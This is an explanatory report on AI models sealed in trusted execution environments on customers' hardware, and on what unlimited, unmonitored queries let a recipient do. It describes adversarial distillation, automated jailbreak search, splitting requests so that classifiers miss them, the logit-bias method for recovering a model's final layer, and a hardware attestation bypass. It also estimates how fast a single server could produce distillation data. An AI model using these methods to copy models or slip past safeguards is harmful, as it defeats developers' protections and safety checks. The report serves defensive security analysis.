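# Distillation and jailbreak search against AI models sealed on a recipient's own hardware

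## What a sealed model hides and what it still gives away

A sealed model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that runs on a customer's own hardware while its weights, the numbers that make it up, stay encrypted or otherwise unreadable to that customer. A hospital or ministry that doesn't want to send its documents to an outside company can run the model itself, and the AI company doesn't have to reveal weights that cost a great deal to train. Organisations that must keep AI on their own premises have often had to build a model themselves or use an open-source one, according to the chip maker NVIDIA's design guide *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Sealed models give them another option, which vendors have begun to sell.

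A recipient who runs a sealed copy of a developer's model cannot read its weights, but can still use the model in ways that put the developer at risk. With no cap on queries, no logs and no account to close, the recipient could train a second model on the first one's answers, or run a program that continuously searches for prompts that bypass the safeguards.

### The weights and why developers hide them

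To generate text with a language model, software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a long series of multiplications to score every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training sets their values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion as of mid-2025.

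Anyone who has a model's weights can run, copy and retrain it without further help. For this reason, RAND, a US research institute, treats the weights as the core of a model's capabilities in its 2024 work on protecting them from theft. Retraining matters most for safety. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests, and a little more training can undo that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred training examples.

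In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, pointed out in its 2024 report on such releases that the developer can then neither withdraw the weights nor moderate what people do with them. The usual alternative is a hosted API (application programming interface), in which the model stays on servers the developer controls and users send inputs and receive outputs over the internet. A sealed model runs on the recipient's own hardware, as an open-weight model can, but its weights stay hidden from the recipient, as a hosted model's do.

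### How a machine can run what its owner cannot read

The owner of a computer can ordinarily inspect anything in its memory. Encrypting the weights on disk does not prevent this, because they have to be decrypted somewhere inside the recipient's machine for the model to run. Techniques for computing on data that stays encrypted exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size.

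That place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) divides this protection into confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the memory with keys the operating system never has. Integrity protects that memory against tampering. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what code is running, which a remote party can check before trusting the machine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that manufacturers fuse the keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt whatever leaves the processor. Since large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), recent hardware extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts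 the links to it and between GPUs.

Attestation lets a developer use this to ship a model. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage because they are of little use to a thief without the key. A loader program starts inside the TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it together with a newly generated public key. The loader sends the signed statement to a key service, which checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to a program the developer approved. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the decryption key with the new public key, so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it. The loader then decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model is ready for questions. If a recipient changed the loader to write the weights to disk, the fingerprint would change and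 the service would not send the key.

The developer learns very little about use from the exchange. A key service under the developer's control can log that a copy started, but not what the recipient then asks. If the machine is air-gapped, meaning that it has no outside network connection, even the record of the start stays with the recipient unless somebody carries it out. Even with a network connection, the developer may not be able to see how the model is used. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the model from the customer and hiding the customer's data from everyone else as independent goals that a single system can meet together. A hospital may buy such a system for the second goal, but meeting that goal removes the view of the traffic that the developer would have had with a hosted service.

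We assume throughout that the seal holds, so the recipient never reads the weights out of the hardware. Published physical attacks put this in doubt. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing under $1,000 to watch traffic on a server's memory bus, extracted keys that underpin attestation, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection. The assumption is generous to the developer, but it lets us consider separately what the recipient can learn from the model's answers. If the answers alone give away most of what the developer wanted to protect, better hardware will not help.

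### What comes out of the box

The recipient of a sealed model can choose its inputs and see every output. Security researchers call this black-box access, in contrast to white-box access, where the attacker also sees the weights and the intermediate values of the computation. Customers of a hosted API have the same kind of access as the recipient.

The developer partly decides how much an output contains. A system can return only the finished answer, or it can also return the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write before the answer and that developers often hide from users. Some systems return logits, the scores for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. A developer who ships a sealed model can keep the trace and the logits inside the TEE, but the answer has to leave it.

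Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and it can be done without seeing the teacher's weights. Suppose a shop wants a small model that writes courteous replies to complaints about late parcels. It invents ten thousand complaints, sends them to a large model, and trains the small model to produce the same replies. The student gains some of the teacher's skill at this task. Developers constantly distill their own models to get cheaper ones. Distillation is called adversarial when someone does it without the permission of the teacher's developer, often in breach of the terms of use.

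Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, states that the student model's ability depends in part on how many outputs the attacker can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. It adds that the student can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safety measures. A recipient who succeeds in distilling a sealed model also holds the student's weights, and so has an imperfect imitation that it can read, retrain and pass on.

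A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Using one takes nothing out of the building where the model is kept. Suppose a bookshop's assistant has instructions never to reveal how a detective novel ends. It refuses to name the murderer, but when asked to write the letter the murderer sends home from prison, it writes the letter and signs it with the murderer's name. If asking for the letter worked for every novel in the shop, it would be a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and whoever found it would not have to search again. Real jailbreaks use similar methods. Attackers rephrase a request, break it into steps or set it in a different context, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

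Finding such an input mostly takes repeated attempts, which software can automate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes in its second key update that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it may not apply exactly to ordinary jailbreaks. But someone running the model on their own hardware can make far more than ten attempts.

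The engineering literature on TEEs mostly leaves these routes aside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require defences against attempts to extract the weights from the deployed model, but their catalogue of risks covers flawed hardware, leaked keys and compromised build systems, not distillation through outputs. NVIDIA's list of what its architecture does not protect against includes application bugs and an operator who switches the workload off, but not learning from the answers. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for faster private inference, explicitly puts model stealing through prompts and responses out of scope. Leaving this problem out is reasonable, since no memory protection can stop a customer from reading replies it is entitled to read. But it means that "protecting the model" in such documents refers only to protecting the weights.

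### Three layers of protection

Safeguards fall into three layers based on where they have to run. For a sealed model, this grouping is more useful than the Frontier Model Forum's grouping by technique.

- **Secrecy of the weights.** In a sealed model the TEE and attestation provide it. On a hosted API it comes from keeping the file on servers the developer controls.
- **Safeguards that travel with the model.** Some of these are in the weights themselves: the developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and will normally have trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others run beside the model. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. A related device, the probe, reads the main model's internal values while it computes.
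- **Provider-side controls.** These need the developer to see the traffic: rate caps, logs, account bans, and patches made after the developer has seen an attack. Checks on who the user is, and human review of suspicious exchanges, belong here too.

Safeguards shipped with a model depend on the weights staying secret. With an open-weight model, a user can train the refusals away and choose not to run the classifier. Inside a TEE the recipient can do neither, because it cannot access the weights and a loader without the classifier would fail attestation. This is the best argument for sealing, and it applies to safety as much as to trade secrets. A slight qualification is that the loader is normally open to inspection, so that the recipient can check that it does not leak the recipient's documents. A developer who wants the classifier to be as unreadable as the model therefore has to encrypt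 it too, and cannot rely on rules written into the loader staying secret.

The dependence on provider-side controls is easier to overlook. When a classifier on a hosted service judges an exchange harmful, it blocks the reply and records that judgment as a flag. The developer can respond to flags by sending the exchange to a human reviewer, ending the session, closing the account or, in severe cases, going to the police. In a sealed copy without monitoring, the classifier still blocks replies, but nobody reads the flags. A recipient whose attempt is blocked simply learns what does not work and can try again at once.

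Logs also reveal patterns that no single exchange shows. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can evade some classifiers by splitting a harmful request into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading it over several accounts. It recommends keeping logs because patterns missed in real time can show up later. This is even more true of distillation, since ten thousand polite replies about parcels contain no harmful exchange to block, and only somebody looking at the whole volume could guess their purpose.

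The query budget is the number of queries a user can send, or tokens they can receive, before somebody stops them. On a hosted service, it depends on price, rate caps and how soon the developer notices. For a sealed copy without monitoring, it depends on how fast the recipient's machines run and how long the recipient is willing to run them.

| | Open weights | Sealed local copy without monitoring | Hosted API |
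|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Yes, in full | No, while the seal holds | No |
| Retraining | Unrestricted; safety training comes off cheaply | Not of the model itself, but the recipient can train another model on its outputs | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one; users can train another model on the outputs they obtain |
| Number of queries | As many as the user's hardware can run | As many as the recipient's hardware can run | Up to the rate cap, the user's money or a ban |
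| Logging | None by the developer | None that reaches the developer | The developer can log all traffic |
| Bans | Impossible once the user has the file | At most, refusing the key at the next start, and only if the machine must ask for one | The developer can close an account at any time |
| Patching after release | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain | Depends on the recipient installing it; the old copy keeps working | The developer changes the model or its classifiers for every user |

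The columns describe pure cases. Real sealed products may keep some limits, such as an expiry date, and the developer of a hosted API can log use and ban users but may not do so well. The retraining row also slightly overstates the safety of hosted models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

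As the middle column shows, the sealed copy resembles the hosted API on reading and retraining the weights, but is close to an open-weight release on queries, logging, bans and patching. The value of hiding the weights without provider-side controls therefore depends on the main threat. If the main danger is that people retrain models to strip out their safeguards, the sealed copy should be nearly as safe as the API. If hosted models are protected in practice because attackers run out of queries, or because the developer sees them and responds, the seal protects much less than its cryptography suggests. No published study appears to have tested these two possibilities against each other on a sealed model.

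## Sealed deployments on the market and the limits they impose

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar at the time. By December 2026 a bank or a ministry could order models from all three developers to run on its own premises, though only some of these products come close to the unmonitored sealed copy described above. Vendors' announcements and product pages give the terms of an offer, but not how many queries customers send or whether anyone has used a local copy for distillation or jailbreak search.

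### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud software outside Google's own data centres and comes in two versions. The air-gapped version runs fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026). The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware while Google manages the software. Air-gapped customers already had Gemini by April 2026, when Google began a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models for connected customers.

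Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that an on-premises Gemini installation can range from a single server to hundreds of racks, and that the air-gapped version has US government authorisation for Secret and Top Secret work. A customer doing that kind of work is unlikely to share its prompts with Google.

Neither Google executive explains how the weights stay hidden. Shirodkar's announcement includes an endorsement of confidential computing, which means running software inside TEEs, as a gain in privacy and security. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, says it protects users' prompts and fine-tuning data but doesn't mention weights. The same hardware can also protect weights, so Google probably uses it for that too, but this is an inference.

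NVIDIA's reference to fine-tuning data also raises the question of whether customers can fine-tune Gemini on their premises. If they can, they regain a limited form of retraining, with the same risk to the safeguards as on a hosted fine-tuning service. Shirodkar, however, recommends giving the model relevant documents with each question, and presents this as removing the need for fine-tuning.

Google's partner Dell, which sells servers for the product, advertised Gemini on them with "a single, predictable per-server license" in *A Partnership Made for Data Control*. Under such a licence, a customer who has paid for the server needs only electricity and time to send another million queries. The advertisement predates the 2025 launch, so the terms may have changed.

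Sambi also introduced an AI gateway, which passes requests to the models, applies quotas and logs every call. Sambi presents the quotas as a way to guarantee capacity to a customer's most important applications, and the logs as a help to customers who face audits, although both resemble provider-side controls. The announcement doesn't specify who reads the logs. On an air-gapped system, Google could hardly read them unless somebody carried them out. On a connected system, Google manages the software through a channel, but neither executive says whether prompts or usage figures are sent back through it. They also don't mention safety classifiers or how an air-gapped site receives a new model.

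### Cirrascale's Gemini appliance

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a San Diego company that runs AI servers for other organisations, announced that it would offer Gemini on a single machine. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) draws on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. Dell makes the server, which has eight NVIDIA GPUs, and Google certifies it. The server can be kept in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's building, and either Cirrascale or the customer can own it. The preview began immediately, and general availability was expected in June or July.

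Driggers said that the model stays entirely in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected hardware, the machine shuts down, records the violation, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again. These details come only from Driggers. Cirrascale confirms on its product page that it offers both connected and air-gapped deployments, but the page does not mention volatile memory, the tamper response, prices, logs or safeguards.

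Driggers didn't explain whether an air-gapped appliance needs to get the weights or a key from Google again after an ordinary power cut. If it can reload by itself from an encrypted copy, Google can't even refuse a restart.

Customers can pay per user, per token, or at a fixed price per appliance regardless of use. Per-token billing requires someone to count the tokens and report the total to the seller, and a very large total would at least reveal heavy use. A fixed price requires no such reporting, and extra queries cost the customer nothing until the appliance reaches capacity.

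Heavy use wouldn't necessarily look strange. Driggers recommended the appliance for AI agents that run around the clock and use spare capacity outside office hours. An automated jailbreak search would produce much the same load.

The appliance deletes a user's inputs at the end of each session unless the customer chooses to save them. Cirrascale's management software lets administrators rank users, allot tokens by role and change how much text a request may contain. VentureBeat doesn't report any arrangement for Cirrascale or Google to inspect prompts and answers.

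To install a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the appliance to Google over a private line. Customers who can never connect receive a new server, and the old one is wiped. Fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks would presumably arrive the same way, so an air-gapped customer would need a new server delivered. Driggers mentioned no deadline for accepting an update. He insisted that nothing was missing from the model, but VentureBeat does not report whether it comes with a safety classifier.

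### Claude and OpenAI models on AWS AI Factories

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models and models from OpenAI would run in customers' data centres through a product called AI Factories. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines to the standards of its own cloud. Customers therefore do not run sealed copies of the models themselves. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) says the customer provides the data-centre hardware. This appears to be a mistake, since both Amazon and Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) say that AWS supplies the chips, networks and storage.

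An AWS AI Factory keeps a link to a "parent" region of the public AWS cloud for management, so it is not air-gapped. Prompts and answers stay on site unless the customer connects outside services (Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026). Setup normally takes three to six months once the building is ready. Amazon compared the product to a private AWS region when it announced the original hardware package in 2025 (*New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments*).

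AI Factory customers reach Claude through Bedrock, the same AWS service that offers it in the cloud. AWS manages the rate limits and quotas in the cloud, according to Anthropic's documentation. AWS also operates the machines in an AI Factory, so it could presumably impose limits there too, but Business Quarter gives no quotas or prices.

Amazon says the accelerators run under "Zero Operator Access", provided by a security system called Nitro v7, and that model providers have no access to customers' content. These promises concern the customer's data, but the system may also serve the developer. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude leave its usual environments. Amazon also says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but doesn't describe how the weights are encrypted. The customer doesn't administer the machines, so it has less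 opportunity to attack the software than the owner of a Cirrascale appliance. But it controls the building, so physical attacks such as *TEE.fail* remain a concern.

Anthropic's published diagram of the system shows automated safety checks inside the customer's data centre. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), a summary of Japanese coverage, reports that any data the system retains also stays there, while management and software updates come through the outside AWS region. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026) reports that new Claude models arrive as they reach AWS regions. Anthropic can therefore probably change a classifier at an AI Factory much faster than Google could on an air-gapped server. Neither HeadTopics nor Business Quarter explains whether a flag from those checks reaches anyone outside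 the building.

Amazon also allows a group of organisations, such as the agencies in a national AI programme, to share one installation. The "recipient" is then a community of users, and a developer with no access to content couldn't tell which of them was behind a suspicious pattern.

### How close they come to unlimited use

| | Google, air-gapped | Google, connected | Cirrascale appliance | AWS AI Factories |
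|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Google supplies it | The customer's own | Cirrascale or the customer owns it | AWS supplies and operates it |
| Outside connection | None | Yes | Optional; a brief one for updates | Yes, to a parent AWS region |
| Cost of extra queries | Unclear | None under Dell's per-server licence | None under the fixed price | Unclear |
| Who can read prompts | The customer; Google only if someone hands over logs | The customer; Google's access unclear | The customer, if it saves them | The customer; not Anthropic or OpenAI |
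| Safety checks beside the model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Automated, on site (Claude) |
| New versions | Unclear | Google manages them | Private connection or a replacement server | Through the parent region |

An air-gapped Cirrascale appliance at a fixed price comes closest to unlimited, unmonitored use, though its eight GPUs still limit how much the customer can run. An AI Factory is more like a hosted API in the customer's building, except that the developer cannot read the traffic.

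Most of the quotas and logs in these products restrict the customer's employees but do little to restrict the customer itself. A bank can use them to catch a trader who misuses the model or an intruder with a stolen password. But the people who set the quotas and read the logs work for the bank's management, so if management decided to distill the model, the developer would have to rely on the contract, any safeguards inside the seal, and the hardware's limited speed.

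Customers' public statements do little to show how likely either attack is. In Sambi's announcement, the chief executive of Samsung SDS says that Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud analyses factory data for maintenance and quality control, a use very different from either attack. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organisations "looking to" bring Claude on site. Wheatley describes Akbank as already using it, but Petrobras told Amazon only that it was exploring the idea. The lack of reported distillation from a local copy is also weak evidence, because nobody outside the customer can notice it.

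### Why customers refuse to be watched

Many regulated companies had used Anthropic's Claude models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. They objected when Anthropic ended this for its most capable models in June 2026, starting with Fable 5, and began to keep the data for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Anthropic argued that it needed to store data for a meaningful period, but didn't claim that the period had to be 30 days.

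Companies in regulated industries accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets another company store sensitive material may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about who can see it. Some large buyers limited their use instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information, says that Nvidia used its own models instead of Fable for sensitive work. It also says that a large US utility cancelled a planned test because Anthropic wouldn't agree to irrevocable zero data retention. The arms maker Northrop Grumman avoids outside storage by running open models on air-gapped servers.

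Customers also worry that developers will learn from the data they see. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that by default they don't train on data from enterprise customers. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid such training, but remains uneasy about the usage data that both companies may still collect. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that buyers have begun to ask for proof that a vendor cannot see their data. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells a hosted service in which prompts stay encrypted outside a TEE and each answer comes with an attestation report. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the prompts. A developer can therefore lose the ability to see traffic even when its model stays in the cloud.

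Anthropic responded to its critics on 1 September 2026 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this scheme, customers can store activity logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or work on cyber or biological weapons. The systems send flags to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases that autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they waited.

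More than 100 customers helped design the scheme, and Help Net Security's reading is that they had objected only to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Many already employ people cleared to read privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information, and were content for those people to handle the alerts. This works well against a thief who uses a bank's credentials, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. But if the bank itself misuses the model, the alert goes to the bank's own staff. Rate limits stay the same under the scheme, so the hosted service still caps that customer's queries. An air-gapped appliance at a fixed price would not give the developer even that cap.

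## Theory and arithmetic: what unlimited queries can obtain

A customer with no cap on queries still has to turn the model's answers into something it can use, and how hard that is depends on what it wants to copy. The most ambitious goal is to work out the model's weights, which would defeat the seal entirely. A customer could instead train a different set of weights to answer as the original does on every input. It could also copy a single skill, such as replying to complaints about late parcels, regardless of how the copy behaves on anything else.

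Researchers call all of these model extraction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" for agreement with the original on all inputs and "accuracy" for matching its performance on a particular kind of data. A student model can have high accuracy and low fidelity, which would be good enough for a business that only uses it to answer complaints.

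Distillation is copying a model's behaviour or one of its skills. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formulates it as a minimisation problem. The attacker sends N inputs x₁ … x_N to the target f, where N cannot exceed the query budget B, and looks for a student f′ that minimises the total discrepancy between f′(x) and f(x). A larger B helps a customer train a student, but it helps much less with recovering the target's weights.

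### Solving for the weights of simple models

Exact recovery of a simple model can take very few queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) begins with logistic regression, which turns a list of numbers into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum t into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−t). Anyone who sees the probability can reverse this formula to get t.

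Suppose a lender's model outputs a weighted sum of income and debt, plus a constant. Three queries are enough to copy it completely. Setting both inputs to zero gives the constant. Raising only income to one unit changes the output by the income weight, and doing the same with debt gives the debt weight. A model of this kind with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data the lender used to train it.

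Tramèr and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. On another service, BigML, they needed at most 4,013 queries to copy a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no style questions. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

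They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations have no closed-form solution, so they trained a copy to fit the answers. With 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. With a tenth as many queries, 1,112, it already agreed on 98% of the test data.

These attacks relied on confidence values, the precise probabilities that the services returned with each prediction. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted label, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the targets on over 99% of inputs. Hiding the confidence values therefore worked mainly by making the attack longer, which is much less useful on a machine the attacker owns than on a service that charges for each query.

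### Why logits reveal a language model's width

Language models are far larger, and nobody has recovered a whole one through queries. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several production models by exploiting the last step of the computation.

Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, its working state is a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

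A tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, for example, returns five logits with each answer but computes all five from the same two numbers. Once an attacker has seen two sets of logits that are not multiples of each other, every further set is a weighted sum of those two. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting the sets that are not weighted sums of earlier ones.

The same method works on real models, but rounding errors obscure the count, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in how much each additional direction contributes. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

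A further step recovers the final layer's weight matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attacker gets an equivalent matrix but cannot tell which of the many equivalent matrices is in the developer's file.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (a rescaled form of the logits) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. With a large enough bonus, an attacker could push any four tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, read their log-probabilities, subtract the bonus, and repeat with the next four.

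With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found, 1,024 and 2,048. Carlini's team also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish them. They estimated that extracting either version's full final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000 and take up to 400 million queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

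OpenAI and Google responded by restricting queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. The restriction doesn't prevent the attack but, according to Carlini and colleagues, makes it about ten times as expensive. Anthropic's API never offered a logit bias and wasn't vulnerable. A developer shipping a sealed model would do better to leave the feature out too, because running ten times as many queries on a fixed-price appliance takes the customer only more machine time. Leaving it out also works without anyone monitoring the traffic.

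### Why the rest of the weights stay hidden

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

The attack stops at the final layer because that layer is a plain multiplication, while the earlier layers include nonlinear operations. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going one layer deeper. In the accompanying web post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could extend to the whole model.

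Older attacks can recover every layer of some small networks, but they need to change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. A language model takes whole tokens, which an attacker can't change slightly. Its layers also contain components those attacks can't handle, and its outputs have limited precision.

A shortage of queries doesn't explain the failure. Five queries per parameter were enough for the small network of 2016. At that ratio, an attacker would need five trillion queries for a model with a trillion parameters. A machine that answered 10,000 one-token queries a second would finish in about 16 years, and ten such machines would finish in less than two. There is no reason to think the ratio would hold at that size, but the calculation suggests that attackers mainly lack a method for using the answers, which removing the query cap doesn't give them.

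No one has proved that such a method is impossible, either. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that current theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. The seal's protection against exact recovery by queries thus depends on how good attacks currently are. That protection seems strong for now, and removing the query cap doesn't obviously weaken it.

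### What TEE researchers count as success

Distillation doesn't need the weights, and here the research on TEEs offers little guidance, because of how it measures success.

Much of this research deals with phones and desktop computers whose GPUs have no TEE. Running a whole model in the processor's TEE can make it 50 times slower, so designers keep some parts of the model inside and run the rest on the unprotected GPU. The exposed parts could help an attacker build a copy. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five such designs on image classifiers. They started a student model from the exposed weights, trained it on a small number of the original model's answers, and measured its accuracy.

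Li and colleagues used an attacker who sees only the labels the model returns as their baseline. Students built against the five earlier designs were on average 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as that attacker's student. Taking an unprotected model gave a ratio of 4.57, so the earlier designs had protected very little. Against the team's own design, TEESlice, the ratio fell to 1.32.

In this field, a perfect seal leaves the attacker with only black-box access. Li and colleagues call that baseline the "upper bound" on what such designs can offer, and state that they don't try to reduce what the outputs leak. In their results on one standard set of images, the original model (a network called ResNet18) was right 82% of the time and the black-box attacker's student model only 15%. They assumed an attacker whose queries amounted to less than 1% of the training data, so the low score reflects that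 small budget as well as the lack of access to the weights.

Li and colleagues also tried budgets of up to 30,000 queries and found no significant difference, at any budget, between attacks on TEESlice and attacks on a fully shielded model. This is good evidence that TEESlice leaks nothing more than full shielding does, but it does not show whether a fully shielded model is safe from someone who can make 30,000 or 30 million queries.

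The convention was still in use in September 2026. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several published schemes that disguise weights before passing them to the GPU, and proposed a stronger one. They judged it by whether it reduced the attacker's copy to the black-box level, again assuming an attacker who typically collects less than 1% of the original amount of task data. They excluded GPUs with built-in confidential computing, where a large sealed model would be more likely to run.

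*SecureInfer* (2025) is an exception, because its threat model includes an attacker who trains a close copy of the model through black-box queries. Its defense is output perturbation, which alters the answers slightly to make them worse training data. On a hosted service, a provider can hope to degrade the answers more for a thief than for honest users. The recipient of a sealed model may be both thief and customer, in which case any change large enough to ruin the copy could also ruin the product the recipient paid for.

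### How much one server can produce

A sealed copy's response speed depends on the model, the chips and the number of requests the server handles at once, so the figures here are assumptions meant to show rough scale.

A server producing 10,000 output tokens a second across all its requests would produce 864 million tokens a day. If the recipient wanted 16 million exchanges, about the scale of distillation that Anthropic has reported on its hosted service, and each answer was 2,000 tokens long, it would need 32 billion tokens. The server would take about 37 days to produce them.

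Changing either assumption changes the result in proportion:

| Output speed | 500 tokens per exchange | 2,000 tokens per exchange | 10,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens a second | 93 days | 370 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 tokens a second | 9 days | 37 days | 185 days |
| 100,000 tokens a second | 22 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

The right-hand column matters for models that reason at length before they answer. Even if the developer keeps the reasoning trace inside the TEE, the server still has to generate it, so a recipient may wait for 10,000 tokens and receive 500. Hiding the trace therefore reduces what the recipient learns per hour as well as per answer.

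The 37-day estimate ignores the time the server spends reading inputs. The work would also take longer if the customer used the machine for its real business during the day, leaving only the idle hours. Encryption slows the server too, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured this slowdown for a small Llama 2 model on both CPUs and GPUs. A 10% loss of speed would add about four days. None of these delays changes the overall conclusion much, and a customer in a hurry can buy more servers.

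Narrower goals take far less time. At the same speed and length, the server could generate 10,000 replies to parcel complaints in 33 minutes. Li and colleagues describe black-box stealing of image classifiers as expensive because it usually takes tens of thousands of queries. With a language model, 30,000 exchanges would take the server an hour and 40 minutes.

So the hardware limit might stop a customer from quickly copying everything a large model can do, but it would do little to stop them from copying one skill. The limit also lets a developer that knows how many servers it has licensed, and for how long, calculate the most text a customer could have generated. A 30-day licence for the server above allows about 26 billion tokens.

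### What a ban is worth

Jailbreak search works differently from distillation, since the attacker may need only one success. A simple model shows how much the threat of a ban matters. Suppose each query has a probability p of finding a working jailbreak and a probability b of getting the account closed, and otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance of success before the ban is

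p + (1 − p − b)p + (1 − p − b)²p + … = p/(p + b).

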